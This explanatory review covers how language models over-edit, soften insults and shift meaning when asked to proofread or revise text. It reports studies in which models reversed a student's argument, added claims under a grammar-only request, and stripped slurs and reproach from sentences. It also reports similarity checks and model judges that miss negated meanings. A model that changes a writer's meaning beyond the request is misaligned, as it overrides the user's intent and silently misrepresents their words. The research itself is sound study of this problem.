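# Softened insults, changed tone and lost meaning in text edited by language models

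## What can an edit change besides the wording?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time, having learned from a large amount of existing writing which piece is likely to come next. Many people use chat products built on these models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to correct, polish or rewrite something they have already written. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports that over a billion people use language models each week and that help with writing is the most common use.

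The edited text is usually cleaner, but it often also differs in ways the writer never requested. An insult may become a polite remark, a "perhaps" may disappear, or an essay that argued against something may become neutral. Over-editing means changing more of a text than the request called for. Softening means replacing an insult, a criticism or a strong word with a milder one, and meaning drift is any difference between what the author's text said and what the edited text says. A model that replaces every "start" with "begin" has over-edited with almost no drift, while a single mistaken correction can reverse a sentence's meaning. Whether the pattern counts as sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear even when it is inaccurate or against their interests, depends on what causes it, but one can describe the changes without knowing the cause.

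### Kinds of edit

Professional editors worked out who may change what long before language models existed. Editors Canada's *Definitions of editorial skills* defines proofreading as a check of the final, laid-out text for small mechanical errors and inconsistencies. Copy editing covers grammar, spelling, punctuation, usage and consistency, and includes querying doubtful facts. Stylistic editing goes further and can change sentence length, jargon, tone, voice and level of formality. Rewriting creates new material from content the writer supplied. In all of these, the editor should try to work "without altering intended meaning".

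A proofreader corrects errors, so they would leave a rude but correctly spelled sentence alone. A copy editor might query it in the margin. A stylistic editor may adjust the tone, because that is what the writer hired them to do, and a rewriter may replace every word as long as the content stays the same. Someone who asks an editor to "make this friendlier" is allowing a change of attitude, and probably some loss of severity, but hardly a change to the facts.

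People often use "proofreading" loosely to mean a general check, according to *About proofreading and editing*, a guide from the UK's Chartered Institute of Editing and Proofreading (CIEP). Someone who types "proofread this" into a chat window may want commas fixed or may want the whole text to read better, and the request alone doesn't show which.

*A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) sets out a scale of edits that runs from spelling to grammar, then to local improvements in clarity, concision or tone, and then to reordering the argument. Grouping tone with concision seems to understate its effect, since changing a sentence's tone can remove its point. *Making Revisions Understandable* (2026), a survey of revision research, describes a common split between surface-level edits, such as grammar and formatting, and meaning-changing edits, such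 as new information or corrected facts. Softening fits neither group well, because it changes the message readers take away without adding information or correcting a fact.

In experiments, researchers give the model these kinds of edit as instructions. The seven prompts in *Watermark in the Classroom* (2025) range from the strictest, which allows only spelling and grammar corrections and forbids changes to wording, phrasing or style, to the loosest, which is to expand the essay. Abdulhai and colleagues use five requests: general revision, minimal edits, grammar only, completion and expansion. The narrow requests are the most informative, because if a model changes an argument when told to fix only the grammar, nothing in the request permitted that change.

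### The layers of a sentence

Even a short sentence serves several purposes, and an edit can disturb one while leaving the others mostly intact. The examples in the table are invented.

| Layer | What it is | An edit that changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the text asserts about the world | "The bridge failed in March" → "The bridge failed in May" |
| Stance | The position a text takes for, against or between the sides of a question | "The council should reject the plan" → "The plan has strengths and weaknesses" |
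| Expressed certainty | How sure the text sounds, whether or not the claim is true | "This may cause delays" → "This causes delays" |
| Force of a criticism | How severe it is, and whom it blames | "You broke the printer" → "The printer is broken" |
| Tone | The attitude toward the reader or subject, such as anger or warmth | "Send it today" → "Would you mind sending it today?" |
| Register | The level of formality | "We can't" → "We cannot" |
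| Voice | The habits of wording and sentence structure that make a text recognisably one person's | "It rained. Again. Of course." → "Predictably, it rained again." |

Real edits tend to change several layers at once. Abdulhai and colleagues print a passage from a student's essay on self-driving cars, which said that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready". Asked to correct only the grammar, Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, returned a version in which "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". This reverses the premise, so it no longer supports the conclusion that America is not ready. The edit also removes "perhaps", which makes the conclusion sound surer, and adds a condition ("until we can implement them efficiently") that makes the stance more favourable to the cars. The more formal "benefits" and "drawbacks" replace "perks"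 and "cons". The main experiment also gave the models an expert's comments on each draft, which may have led them to change more than the grammar.

Softening needs an example of its own, again an invented one. A manager writes:

> Your report is lazy, and you should be embarrassed to have sent it.

The manager asks a model to polish the sentence and gets back:

> The report could benefit from further attention.

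The original contains no error, so a proofreader would have left it alone. Laziness is a fault of people, and calling a report lazy accuses whoever wrote it. The new version drops "your" and "you", so only the report is criticized. It also drops the reproach that sending the report was something to be ashamed of. It replaces a judgment of finished work, "is lazy", with a suggestion, "could benefit", that would be true of nearly any report, including a good one. Even "further" changes the meaning, because it implies that the report has already had some attention, which is close to what the manager was denying.

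Someone who received the first sentence would know that the manager was angry and that the work had fallen short, but someone who received the second might reasonably leave it until next week. Much of this loss was avoidable. "Your report is careless, and you should not have sent it in this state" leaves out the two most hurtful words but keeps the blame on the same person, the judgement of the work and the reproach. A model can make a sentence more polite without removing its meaning, though it may do both in the same edit.

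### Regenerating a text and patching it

A request to fix commas can lead to changes anywhere in a text because chat models normally edit by writing the whole text again, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). A sentence the writer wanted to keep stays the same only if the model reproduces it. *Copy-as-Decode* (Liu, 2026) describes the model as "free to drift" on text that the edit should have left fixed. Liu also found that, in one collection of short document edits and two of program repairs, 74 to 98 per cent of the tokens in the correct result could be copied from the input as whole lines.

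Instead of regenerating the whole text, a model can list its replacements and have an ordinary program apply them. *Causal Edit Serialization* (Robinson, 2026) compares the two methods on the sentence "She walk to school." A model that regenerates the text writes out "She walks to school." in full, while a model that patches it outputs only an instruction to replace "walk" with "walks". The patching model doesn't output "She" or "to school", so it has no opportunity to change them.

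That guarantee covers only the text outside the listed replacements. A model can still list a whole sentence as one replacement and soften it there. The program also has to find the right place for each replacement, which goes wrong when the same words occur twice. In Liu's tests, search-and-replace instructions reproduced the correct document exactly in only 81 to 94 per cent of cases.

Whether a model patches a text or rewrites it depends on the product and on how its maker trained the model. OpenAI trained the model behind canvas, an editing window added to ChatGPT in 2024, to make targeted edits when the user selects a passage, "otherwise favoring rewrites", according to its *Introducing canvas*. A model that can patch a document does not always do so. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave four GPT models tools for reading files, writing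 files and running code. After twenty edits, the documents scored about six points lower on a hundred-point scale of preservation than when the same models regenerated everything directly. The tools were basic, and the models more often wrote out the file contents themselves than changed them with code. The tasks were also large reorganisations, such as splitting a ledger into several files and merging it again, so the result is weak evidence about patching a few sentences of prose.

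### How researchers measure a change

Edit distance, the simplest measure of change, counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another, in characters or in words. Changing "start" to "begin" takes five character edits and barely changes the meaning, whereas changing "the drug is now approved" to "the drug is not approved" takes one and reverses it. Laban and colleagues give the example of a recipe in which 200 g of butter becomes 800 g. To catch such errors, they wrote a separate comparison program for each of 52 kinds of document. General-purpose similarity measures explained at most a quarter of the variation in those programs' scores.

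Word-frequency divergence ignores order and compares how often each word occurs. The usual version, Jensen–Shannon divergence, takes the word proportions $P$ and $Q$ of the two texts and their average $M$, and computes

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_w P(w)\log_2\frac{P(w)}{M(w)}+\tfrac12\sum_w Q(w)\log_2\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}.$$

The result is 0 when each word makes up the same proportion of both texts, and 1 when the texts share no words. Comparing "bad report" with "weak report" gives 0.5, since half the words differ. Comparing "The dog bit the man" with "The man bit the dog" gives 0 even though the meaning changes, because the measure ignores word order.

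An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, arranged so that texts on related matters get similar lists. Researchers compare two lists by the cosine of the angle between them, where 1 means the same direction. People often use this score to measure similarity in meaning, but adding or removing a "not" can change it very little. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its plain negation. Eight of nine embedding models scored the negation as more similar to the headline than the paraphrase was, and the ninth gave a tie. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) examined an embedding model that scored "Global warming is real" as closer to "Global warming is a hoax" (0.81) than to "There is no doubt that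 global warming is real" (0.78).

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) convincingly explains why an automatic check can miss a change in meaning. Reversing an instruction usually takes one word, while paraphrasing it faithfully replaces most of them, so a score based on wording will rate the reversal as closer to the original. Frias audited a check that was supposed to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning had drifted. It flagged none of 56 altered instructions, including one with a similarity score of 0.96 that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug". Edits that softened "must" to "should" were among the hardest to detect. Embeddings can still capture some meaning. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with equal word overlap, the two best of nine set-ups ranked them correctly 79 to 90 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing.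 The test sets were small, with ten pairs in each cell.

Two of the main studies of edited prose used the same embedding model, MiniLM-L6-v2, and reached different conclusions about meaning. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had three models rewrite 300 personal stories, found average similarity scores between 0.84 and 0.90 against the originals, and concluded that the rewriting had changed form rather than content. Abdulhai and colleagues ran student essays through the embedding model and interpreted the shifts as changes of meaning. The texts and requests differed, so the results need not conflict, but neither conclusion follows from the embedding alone. A rewrite can reverse a claim and still score high, and a large shift may partly reflect new vocabulary. The published before-and-after passages are better evidence of changed meaning than the embedding distances.

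Cohen's d, a measure of effect size, puts changes in different features on a common scale. It is the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation, the typical spread of the values. If stories average six contractions before editing and four after, with a standard deviation of two, then d is −1. By convention, anything beyond 0.8 in either direction counts as large. Cohen's d does not measure whether a reader would notice the change, and it depends on which spread is used. Van Nuenen divides by the spread between texts for most features, but by the spread of the individual changes for contractions, first-person pronouns and emotion words. If nearly every story lost exactly one contraction, the second method would give a very large d even though the edit was small.

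Word-list counts are cruder and easier to check. The NRC Emotion Lexicon links English words to eight emotions and to positive or negative sentiment, and a program called LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) sorts words into more than 90 categories. A researcher counts the matches before and after the edit. Because the count ignores negation, "I am not happy with this" adds one to the happy words. Lists of hedging words can miss uncertainty. Truong and colleagues repeat an example from earlier work, "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship", which is plainly uncertain but contains no hedge.

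The remaining option is judgement by people or by another language model. Model judges are cheap, but their scores are affected by things that should not matter. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) altered one sentence in a document and asked seven models to score its similarity to the original. Some models gave lower scores when the altered sentence came early in the document. GPT 5.6 Sol, one of the newer models, gave near-perfect scores to 19-sentence documents whose middle sentence had been negated. Those scores are defensible as overall ratings but useless for finding the negation.

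In a test closer to editing, Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, planted one change of certainty, frequency or precision, such as "roughly" to "exactly", in each of 80 passages and asked four language models to judge whether the meaning had survived. The judges saw each change once in the otherwise untouched passage and once with the surrounding sentences reworded. One judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, wrongly approved 12 of 73 changes in otherwise untouched passages and 60 of 77 in reworded ones. In one case it identified a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift" and still approved the rewrite. A short checklist naming qualifications, frequency and certainty cut wrong approvals to at most one for three of the judges and to 19 of 80 for the fourth.

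Human readers can also miss changes in meaning or disagree about them. Aksoy and colleagues cite experiments in which people failed to notice altered meanings in coherent text. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), a rewriting model often added a hedge to a number, turning "30%" into "roughly 30%", and the human annotators often disagreed about whether a rewrite preserved the meaning. Some of that disagreement is probably about what "meaning" includes, since a rater who considers only the claim can accept a rewrite that another rater rejects for changing the certainty or tone.

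## How much do models change when asked for a small edit?

### The student essays

In March 2026, Abdulhai and colleagues compared human and model revisions of 86 essays about self-driving cars. The person and the model revised the same draft after reading the same comments, so comparing their versions shows how much of the change is due to the model itself.

The essays come from an existing research collection, described in *ArgRewrite V.2* (Kashefi, Afrin and colleagues, 2022). The writers, most of them students in Pittsburgh, all read one article on the subject and then wrote an opinion piece for a local newspaper. They had to set out the advantages and disadvantages before arguing for one side. First drafts averaged 516 words. A few days later, an expert emailed each writer personal comments, and the writer revised the draft. All of this happened before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.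 Abdulhai and colleagues date the writing to 2021, but *Effective Interfaces for Student-Driven Revision Sessions for Argumentative Writing* (Afrin, Kashefi and colleagues, 2021) reported on the same 86 writers by May of that year, so the essays are probably a little older.

Abdulhai and colleagues gave each first draft and the expert's comments to three small, cheap models, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, Google's gemini-2.5-flash and Anthropic's claude-haiku. Each model revised every essay under each of the paper's five requests.

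The models replaced far more words than the students did. On a scale of word-frequency divergence from 0 to 1, the students' revisions mostly fell between 0.2 and 0.3. For general revisions, claude-haiku averaged 0.476, and it distorted the essays least of the three models. Gpt-5-mini came close to triple the human level, with many essays above 0.7. Students typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5 per cent, but when asked for a "minimal" edit, the models cut pronouns by 31 to 56 per cent and added 40 to 87 per cent more adjectives. The changes under the general request were only slightly larger, with 40 to 60 per cent fewer pronouns and 57 to 90 per cent more adjectives. Emotional vocabulary also increased.

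The grammar request produced the most surprising passages, including Claude Haiku's reversal of "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". A less blatant case came from gpt-5-mini. A student who opposed self-driving cars ended by predicting that they "will be more of a hindrance to society than a help" and recommending that society put its effort into ordinary cars and driver education instead. The paragraph's one clear grammatical error was "Time and energy is". After the edit, the cars were only "likely to be more of a hindrance than a help", and only "in the near term". The edited version keeps the student's recommendation but adds "while continuing cautious, well-regulated testing of autonomous technologies", which the student had never proposed.

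Elsewhere in the same essay, the model added an argument that current AI handles weather and sudden obstacles poorly. The student had listed five places that were testing the cars, including Washington, D.C., and the model wrongly called them "several states".

### What the models were asked to do

The label "minimal" is misleading. The paper's main text describes the request as making only necessary corrections, but the prompt in the appendix reads "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count". That allows a model to replace every sentence, and the models more or less did. Their average word-frequency divergence under this prompt was between 0.570 and 0.616, higher than the 0.476 that claude-haiku reached when asked for a general revision. The figures for pronouns and adjectives therefore describe what happens when someone asks for a rewrite of similar length, and are weak evidence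 about small edits.

The grammar prompt, "Revise this essay for grammar", is narrow, although it doesn't forbid other changes. The expert comments are a problem because they dealt with the quality of the argument and the structure of the essay, as Afrin and colleagues describe. One sample comment to a student includes the phrase "sequence of ideas is inconsistent". A model that receives this comment along with a request to revise for grammar has two conflicting instructions, and if it reorders the argument, it has arguably followed one of them.

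Abdulhai and colleagues also ran the requests without the comments, and the grammar edits then moved the essays much less. Their appendix reports how far each model moved the essays in an embedding space, this time using a Google embedding model. With the comments, grammar edits moved the essays by 0.033 for gemini-2.5-flash and 0.042 for gpt-5-mini. Without them, the figures were 0.012 and 0.013, and claude-haiku's was 0.010. So roughly two thirds of the movement seems to have come from the comments. On the project's website, Abdulhai and colleagues write that models shift meaning more than human editors do "even when prompted only to introduce grammar edits". That summary leaves out the comments, which people usually don't supply when they paste an essay into a chat window and ask for grammar corrections.

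This doesn't show that grammar edits without comments are safe. Reversing the conclusion of a 500-word essay may barely change its embedding. The paper describes such reversals as frequent and gives examples, but it doesn't report how many of the 86 conclusions changed under the grammar request, with or without comments.

The human baseline also needs some care, because the students weren't proofreading. Annotators sorted 1,627 of their sentence-level revisions between the first and second drafts, and Kashefi and colleagues report that 997 changed the content of the essay and only 125 corrected spelling or grammar. The students' divergence of 0.2 to 0.3 therefore reflects substantial rethinking. This makes the general-revision result more striking, and I think it is the part of the experiment that best withstands the objections. With the same comments and permission to change anything, students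 reworked their arguments but kept most of their vocabulary, while the models replaced much of it.

The essays are all on one subject and in one genre, which requires the writer to discuss both sides, so the results may not apply to an angry email or a product review. The models are also the cheaper ones in each company's range. It is unclear which Claude model was tested, because the charts are labelled Claude 3.5 Haiku and the sample essays are labelled Haiku 4.5, a later generation.

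### Did the meaning change, or only the wording?

Abdulhai and colleagues treat a shift in a text's embedding as a change in meaning. Van Nuenen used the same embedding model on personal stories and concluded that their content was preserved, yet cites the essay experiment as a case of "substantial semantic drift".

The two readings come from different comparisons. Van Nuenen compared each story with its own rewrite, and unrelated stories with each other. The average similarity was 0.22 for two random stories and 0.28 for two from the same source. Next to those averages, a rewrite that scores 0.85 looks very close to its original, but some of that similarity is expected, because a rewritten account of a breakup is still about that breakup, whatever else the model changed.

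The student essays all share a subject, so they vary in wording, emphasis and argument. Abdulhai and colleagues plotted them using principal component analysis, which draws a set of points along the directions in which they vary most. A movement that looks negligible next to the gap between two unrelated stories can fill an entire plot of this kind.

A short calculation shows how little the two sets of numbers conflict. If embeddings all have length one, the distance $d$ between two texts follows from their cosine similarity $c$:

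$$d=\sqrt{2(1-c)}.$$

A similarity of 0.85 corresponds to a distance of about 0.55, and the 0.22 similarity between two random stories corresponds to about 1.25. By this measure, a rewrite that van Nuenen counts as faithful is 44 per cent as far from the original as an unrelated story is. Whether that is a lot depends on what changed, which the embedding doesn't show.

Much of the movement in the essay experiment seems to reflect changes in wording. The students made 997 content changes, including 154 to their claims, but their essays moved only a little in the plots. One student started with a draft that was "wary" of self-driving cars and ended with a thesis that society should not adopt them, supported by a new paragraph on lost jobs. If the plots mainly tracked meaning, revisions like that should have produced long arrows.

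The other clue is that the models' versions ended up in a region that contained no human essays. The students had argued on both sides, so a model that only pushed essays toward approval of the cars would have moved them closer to those of students who already approved. A style shared by the models' versions is a better explanation. Shared content may also contribute, since gpt-5-mini kept adding calls for regulation, rigorous testing and public education to the sample essays when the request allowed it.

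None of this supports the opposite conclusion, that high similarity proves the content is intact, since embeddings register negation so poorly.

A better test would use the coding scheme that already exists for these essays. Annotators could label the models' edits as content or surface changes, as they did the students' edits, without knowing who had made them. Three trained annotators who tried the labels on a pilot set of essays agreed well on that distinction (a kappa of 0.71 for whole sentences, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). Kashefi and colleagues also trained a program that separated the two kinds of revision with 93 per cent accuracy, against 58 per cent for always guessing the more common kind. It learned from human revisions, so someone would have to check it on model edits first. A second check would embed two further sets of versions of the essays,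 one in which a careful editor had changed only the style and one in which the editor had changed only a claim. Seeing which set moved in the same direction as the models' versions would suggest whether the models had changed style or meaning.

### Over-correction in grammar correction

Researchers in grammatical error correction study small edits more directly. Human annotators mark which words in a sentence need changing, and the researchers compare a model's changes with the annotators' marks. Over-correction means changing words that contain no error. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) notes that language models do well when the aim is fluent text but struggle when the aim is to change only what is wrong.

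Two numbers describe the result. Precision $P$ is the share of the model's changes that match the annotators' changes, and recall $R$ is the share of the annotators' changes that the model also made. A model that over-corrects has low precision. The usual overall score combines them in a way that gives precision more weight:

$$F_{0.5}=\frac{1.25\,P\,R}{0.25\,P+R}.$$

Most of the test sentences come from learners of English. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) explains that telling a learner a correct phrase is wrong does more harm than overlooking an error, and the weighting reflects that judgement.

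Even early tests of chat models found them changing more than a correction required. *Does Correction Remain A Problem For Large Language Models?* (2023) found that GPT-3.5-Turbo altered the expression and structure of sentences while keeping the grammar and spelling correct. Fang and colleagues tested the same model that year on CoNLL-2014, a standard set of 1,312 sentences. It had a precision of 51.3 and a recall of 62.4, for an overall score of 53.2. The precision figure means that nearly half of the model's changes matched none of the annotators' corrections.

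Newer models still overcorrect. In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, Karpo and Chernodub (2026) tested six commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest their makers offered when the tests began. One prompt was a plain request to fix all grammatical and spelling errors, and to copy the sentence if it had none. The stricter prompt began "Make MINIMAL, PRECISE edits to fix errors. DO NOT rewrite or paraphrase." It then listed 25 permitted kinds of correction, gave eight worked examples and supplied many sentences at once. The table gives the overall scores on CoNLL-2014.

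| Model | Plain request | Strict instructions, examples and batches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 52.03 | 65.83 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.17 | 63.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.30 | 64.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.77 | 66.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48.70 | 60.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.30 | 62.59 |

With the plain request, GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller and older GPT-4.1-mini. It also did worse than GPT-3.5-Turbo had three years earlier with a more elaborate prompt. More capable models don't always make smaller edits, which weakens the objection that Abdulhai and colleagues tested only small models. Claude Opus 4.6 clearly made the smallest edits, so the developers' choices seem to matter too.

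The table also shows how much the request matters. On BEA-2019, a second and larger test set, about 47% of the changes Gemini 3.1 Pro made after the plain request matched none of the annotators' corrections. The strict version reduced that to 26%, and instructions that Karpo and Chernodub had refined for Google's models reduced it to 18%. With those instructions, Gemini was as precise as the best model that researchers had specially trained for the task.

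In a separate comparison on practice data, adding only the ban on rewriting lowered recall by 6 to 22 points, meaning that the models left more real errors uncorrected. Models also changed less when given many sentences at once. Even under the strict instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro left only 34 per cent of sentences untouched when it received them one at a time. With 120 sentences in one request, it left 50 per cent untouched, but the corrected text was less fluent. Karpo and Chernodub guess that a model with more text to process gives less attention to optional improvements, but they did not test this.

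These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because a change that no annotator made can still be justified. Annotators miss errors, and a sentence can often be repaired well in more than one way. *Does Correction Remain A Problem For Large Language Models?* found that many apparent over-corrections in a Chinese test involved real faults in the test sentences. But the models may have seen some of this public test material during training, which would make them look better than they are.

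*Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* has a model correct the same sentence several times and keeps only the changes that recur. This reduces over-correction, which suggests that necessary corrections tend to recur while many optional ones vary from run to run.

### Twenty edits in a row

Writers usually ask a model for several edits, such as fixing the grammar, then reordering two paragraphs, then shortening the ending. The model may write out the whole text again each time. DELEGATE-52, a set of tests that Laban and colleagues published in April 2026, measures the changes that accumulate over such a sequence, although its edits are much larger than a grammar check.

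The design pairs every task with its inverse, so thousands of edits can be marked without writing out the correct answer to each one. For example, a model might split an organisation's accounts into a separate file for each type of expense and then, in a fresh session, merge the files back into one list in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original document, so any difference is damage. Ten round trips in a row make twenty edits, with each trip starting from the result of the previous one.

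The documents are real and come from 52 fields, including recipes, fiction, subtitles, music notation and program code. Most are 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long, and the model also receives related files that it doesn't need. Laban and colleagues ran the sequence on 19 models.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
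| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

A score of 100 means the document was perfectly restored. By the end, the best three models had lost about 25 points on average, and all 19 models averaged a loss of about 50. Laban and colleagues describe the 25-point loss as the corruption of 25 per cent of the content, which is a fair shorthand, but the score doesn't count damaged words. In a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each make up 40 per cent of the score and the tips make up the rest, so one wrong quantity can lower the score more than a reworded sentence.

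Although the averages suggest a gradual decline, a model would typically restore a document almost perfectly several times and then lose 10 to 30 points or more in a single round trip. Failures of that size account for about 80 per cent of all the damage. By the twentieth edit, 38 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's sequences and 55 per cent of GPT-5.4's had included at least one. Someone who checks only the first few results could therefore miss most of the damage. Weaker models mainly dropped material, whereas the strongest ones mainly kept it but got it wrong, and a wrong figure is harder to notice than a missing paragraph.

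Scores after two edits did not always predict scores after twenty. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored nearly the same after two edits (91.5 and 91.1), but 48.3 and 64.1 after twenty. The type of document also made a large difference, and ordinary prose was among the harder types. Seventeen of the 19 models edited Python code without loss, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, scored 98 or more in only 11 of the 52 fields.

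Someone polishing a page of their own writing would probably see better results than these. The models did much worse at splitting and merging documents than at making local changes to wording. The irrelevant files also lowered scores; without them, GPT-5.4 finished at 77.8 instead of 71.5. Document length had an even larger effect. With documents of about 1,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short article, GPT-5.4 scored 97.3 after two edits and 91.4 after twenty. With documents of 10,000 tokens, its score fell to 59.9.

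The models are also improving quickly. The final score rose from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4, and the tested versions are dated about 16 months apart. This is progress in keeping facts and structure intact, because the scoring programs compare items such as quantities, entries and steps. A model could get full marks from many of these programs while making every sentence in the document a little more polite.

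## Do models soften insults and strong language?

In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) directly measured how much a model softens offensive language. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, paraphrase thousands of sentences containing slang, slurs and swear words, and asked linguists to rate the originals and the paraphrases.

### The paraphrase experiment

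The team collected 599 expressions from dictionaries of slang and of LGBT vocabulary. They concentrated on slurs against Black, gay and transgender people and on insults aimed at women, but chose expressions of varying strength. For each expression, they took up to 45 sentences from a large collection of web pages, for a total of 23,347 sentences of 3 to 40 words. The request, "Paraphrase the following sentence", did not mention style or tone. The model paraphrased every sentence three times, producing 70,041 outputs.

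Ten linguists, all native English speakers, then rated a sample of 1,250 originals and one paraphrase of each. Two linguists independently placed each sentence on one of four levels, without knowing whether it was an original or a paraphrase. In these invented examples, "Would you kindly leave?" would be formal or polite, the lowest level, and "Clear off, will you?" would be informal. "Clear off, you halfwit" would be derogatory because it insults someone. The highest level, taboo, is for profane or obscene language.

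| Level of the original | Paraphrases that kept the level | Average shift in levels |
|---|---|---|
| Formal or polite | 87.1% | +0.16 |
| Informal | 51.8% | −0.38 |
| Derogatory | 37.9% | −0.87 |
| Taboo | 15.6% | −1.7 |

Of the taboo sentences, 51.6 per cent became informal, a drop of two levels. Of the derogatory sentences, 58.9 per cent became informal or formal, and about 3 per cent moved up to taboo.

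To calculate the average shift, Ferrara and colleagues number the levels from 1 (formal) to 4 (taboo). Suppose that the originals at level $c$ have $n$ rated paraphrases between them, and that paraphrase number $k$ has level $b_k$. The average shift for that level is

$$\Delta_c=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(b_k-c).$$

The average shift is each paraphrase's level minus the original's level, averaged over all the paraphrases. Suppose three derogatory sentences (level 3) have one paraphrase each, and the linguists rate the paraphrases formal, informal and derogatory. The differences are −2, −1 and 0, so the average shift is −1, a slightly larger drop than the −0.87 in the experiment. The average would also be −1 if all three sentences fell by one level, so the percentages are needed to tell the two cases apart. For the taboo sentences, the average and the percentages together imply that about one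 in six became formal.

GPT-4o-mini lowered taboo sentences by the most levels on average, partly because they had the furthest to fall. A taboo sentence can drop three levels, a derogatory one two and an informal one only one. As a share of the maximum possible drop, the average was 57 per cent for taboo sentences, 44 per cent for derogatory ones and 38 per cent for informal ones. The model also made many harmless, casual sentences formal, so some of the softening may be a side effect of a general tendency towards standard, polite prose.

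The lower half of the scale describes register and the upper half describes offence, so the scale can't separate the two. For example, "You are a disgrace to your profession" is both formal and insulting, and a rater has to choose which of those qualities to score.

Disagreement among raters could also produce some apparent softening. Taboo is the highest rating, so a more tolerant second linguist would rate a taboo sentence lower even if its wording had not changed. But disagreement alone would move about as many sentences up as down. Ferrara and colleagues tested for that balance and firmly rejected it (p < 0.0001), so the downward direction is secure. The 15.6 per cent figure is less certain, and would be more informative next to the share of unchanged taboo sentences that two linguists both rate as taboo.

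One of the printed examples is a question about sexual health that opens by addressing the reader with a homophobic slur. All three paraphrases kept the question but removed the slur. Two replaced it with "individual", and one began "Hey there". The original also described a sex act crudely, and one paraphrase repeated that description word for word. So the model removed the slur more consistently than the crude description, and how much it softened the text varied between paraphrases.

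The result is limited evidence about editing because the model was asked to paraphrase. Paraphrasing calls for different words, and a swear word has few substitutes of equal strength. A request to fix commas gives the model no such reason to change the word. It would be useful to compare the model with people paraphrasing the same sentences, since they might also drop many of the slurs. Ferrara and colleagues attribute the softening to safety training, but they did not test a version of the model from before that training or ask the model to keep the tone.

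GPT-4o-mini is also more than two years old, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on a model from 2026. The closest recent evidence comes from *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026), in which people wrote emails as part of a game. Some were curt, dismissive or annoyed after repeated failures. Language models made the emails more formal and empathetic when rewriting them, like the emails that models write from scratch. This fits the older result, although impatient emails are much milder than slurs.

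### Edits that make language stronger

Rewriting can strengthen language as well as soften it, even when the new version is more formal. *Evaluating Apple Intelligence's Writing Tools for Privacy* (2025) gives examples from the editing feature built into Apple's devices. The ordinary rewrite option changed "I am feeling grouchy" to "I'm feeling a bit grumpy today", and the professional option changed it to "I am experiencing a state of discontent". But the professional option also turned "I felt anger at the end of a telephone call" into a sentence about "intense anger". These are single examples, so they don't show how often each change happens.

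In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) asked several open models to improve argumentative texts and used programs to rate how positive or negative the results were. The texts became more negative in every English collection, including the student essays on self-driving cars, but much more positive in the one German collection. Abdulhai and colleagues had other models revise the same essays and counted the emotional words. General revisions raised the share of negative words by 24 to 38 per cent and the share of positive words even more, by 37 to 54 per cent. The students' own revisions typically changed each category by less than 5 per cent.

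These results are consistent with the paraphrase experiment, because negative words aren't necessarily insults. "Unsafe", "harmful" and "failure" are all negative but acceptable in a polite essay, so an edited complaint could contain more negative words than the original and no longer insult anyone. A request to improve an argument can also call for sharper objections, whereas a plain request to paraphrase doesn't.

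### Can another model detect the softening?

If models could reliably rate offensiveness, a program could use them to compare an edit with its original and warn the writer if the offensiveness had changed. Ferrara and colleagues gave the linguists' task to six small open models, which anyone can download. They listed the four levels in the prompt and asked each model to choose one.

Phi 3.5 Mini, OLMo 2 and Qwen 2.5 mostly rated a paraphrase at the same level as its original. For sentences that Qwen itself rated taboo, its ratings fell by an average of 0.6 of a level, compared with 1.7 in the linguists' ratings. Gemma 2 and Ministral tended to rate paraphrases as formal whatever the original was. Gemma's average shifts came closest to the linguists', but this is weak evidence that it judges well, because that tendency partly determined its ratings. Gemma matched the linguists' rating on 52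 per cent of individual sentences, and the other five models did so on 35 to 45 per cent.

Much simpler programs did about as well or better. Ferrara and colleagues trained several on about 1,800 of the rated sentences, using little more than counts of the words in each. The best one matched the linguists' ratings on 55 per cent of sentences outside its training data. It had an advantage because it was trained on the same linguists' ratings, whereas the language models were given only the names of the levels.

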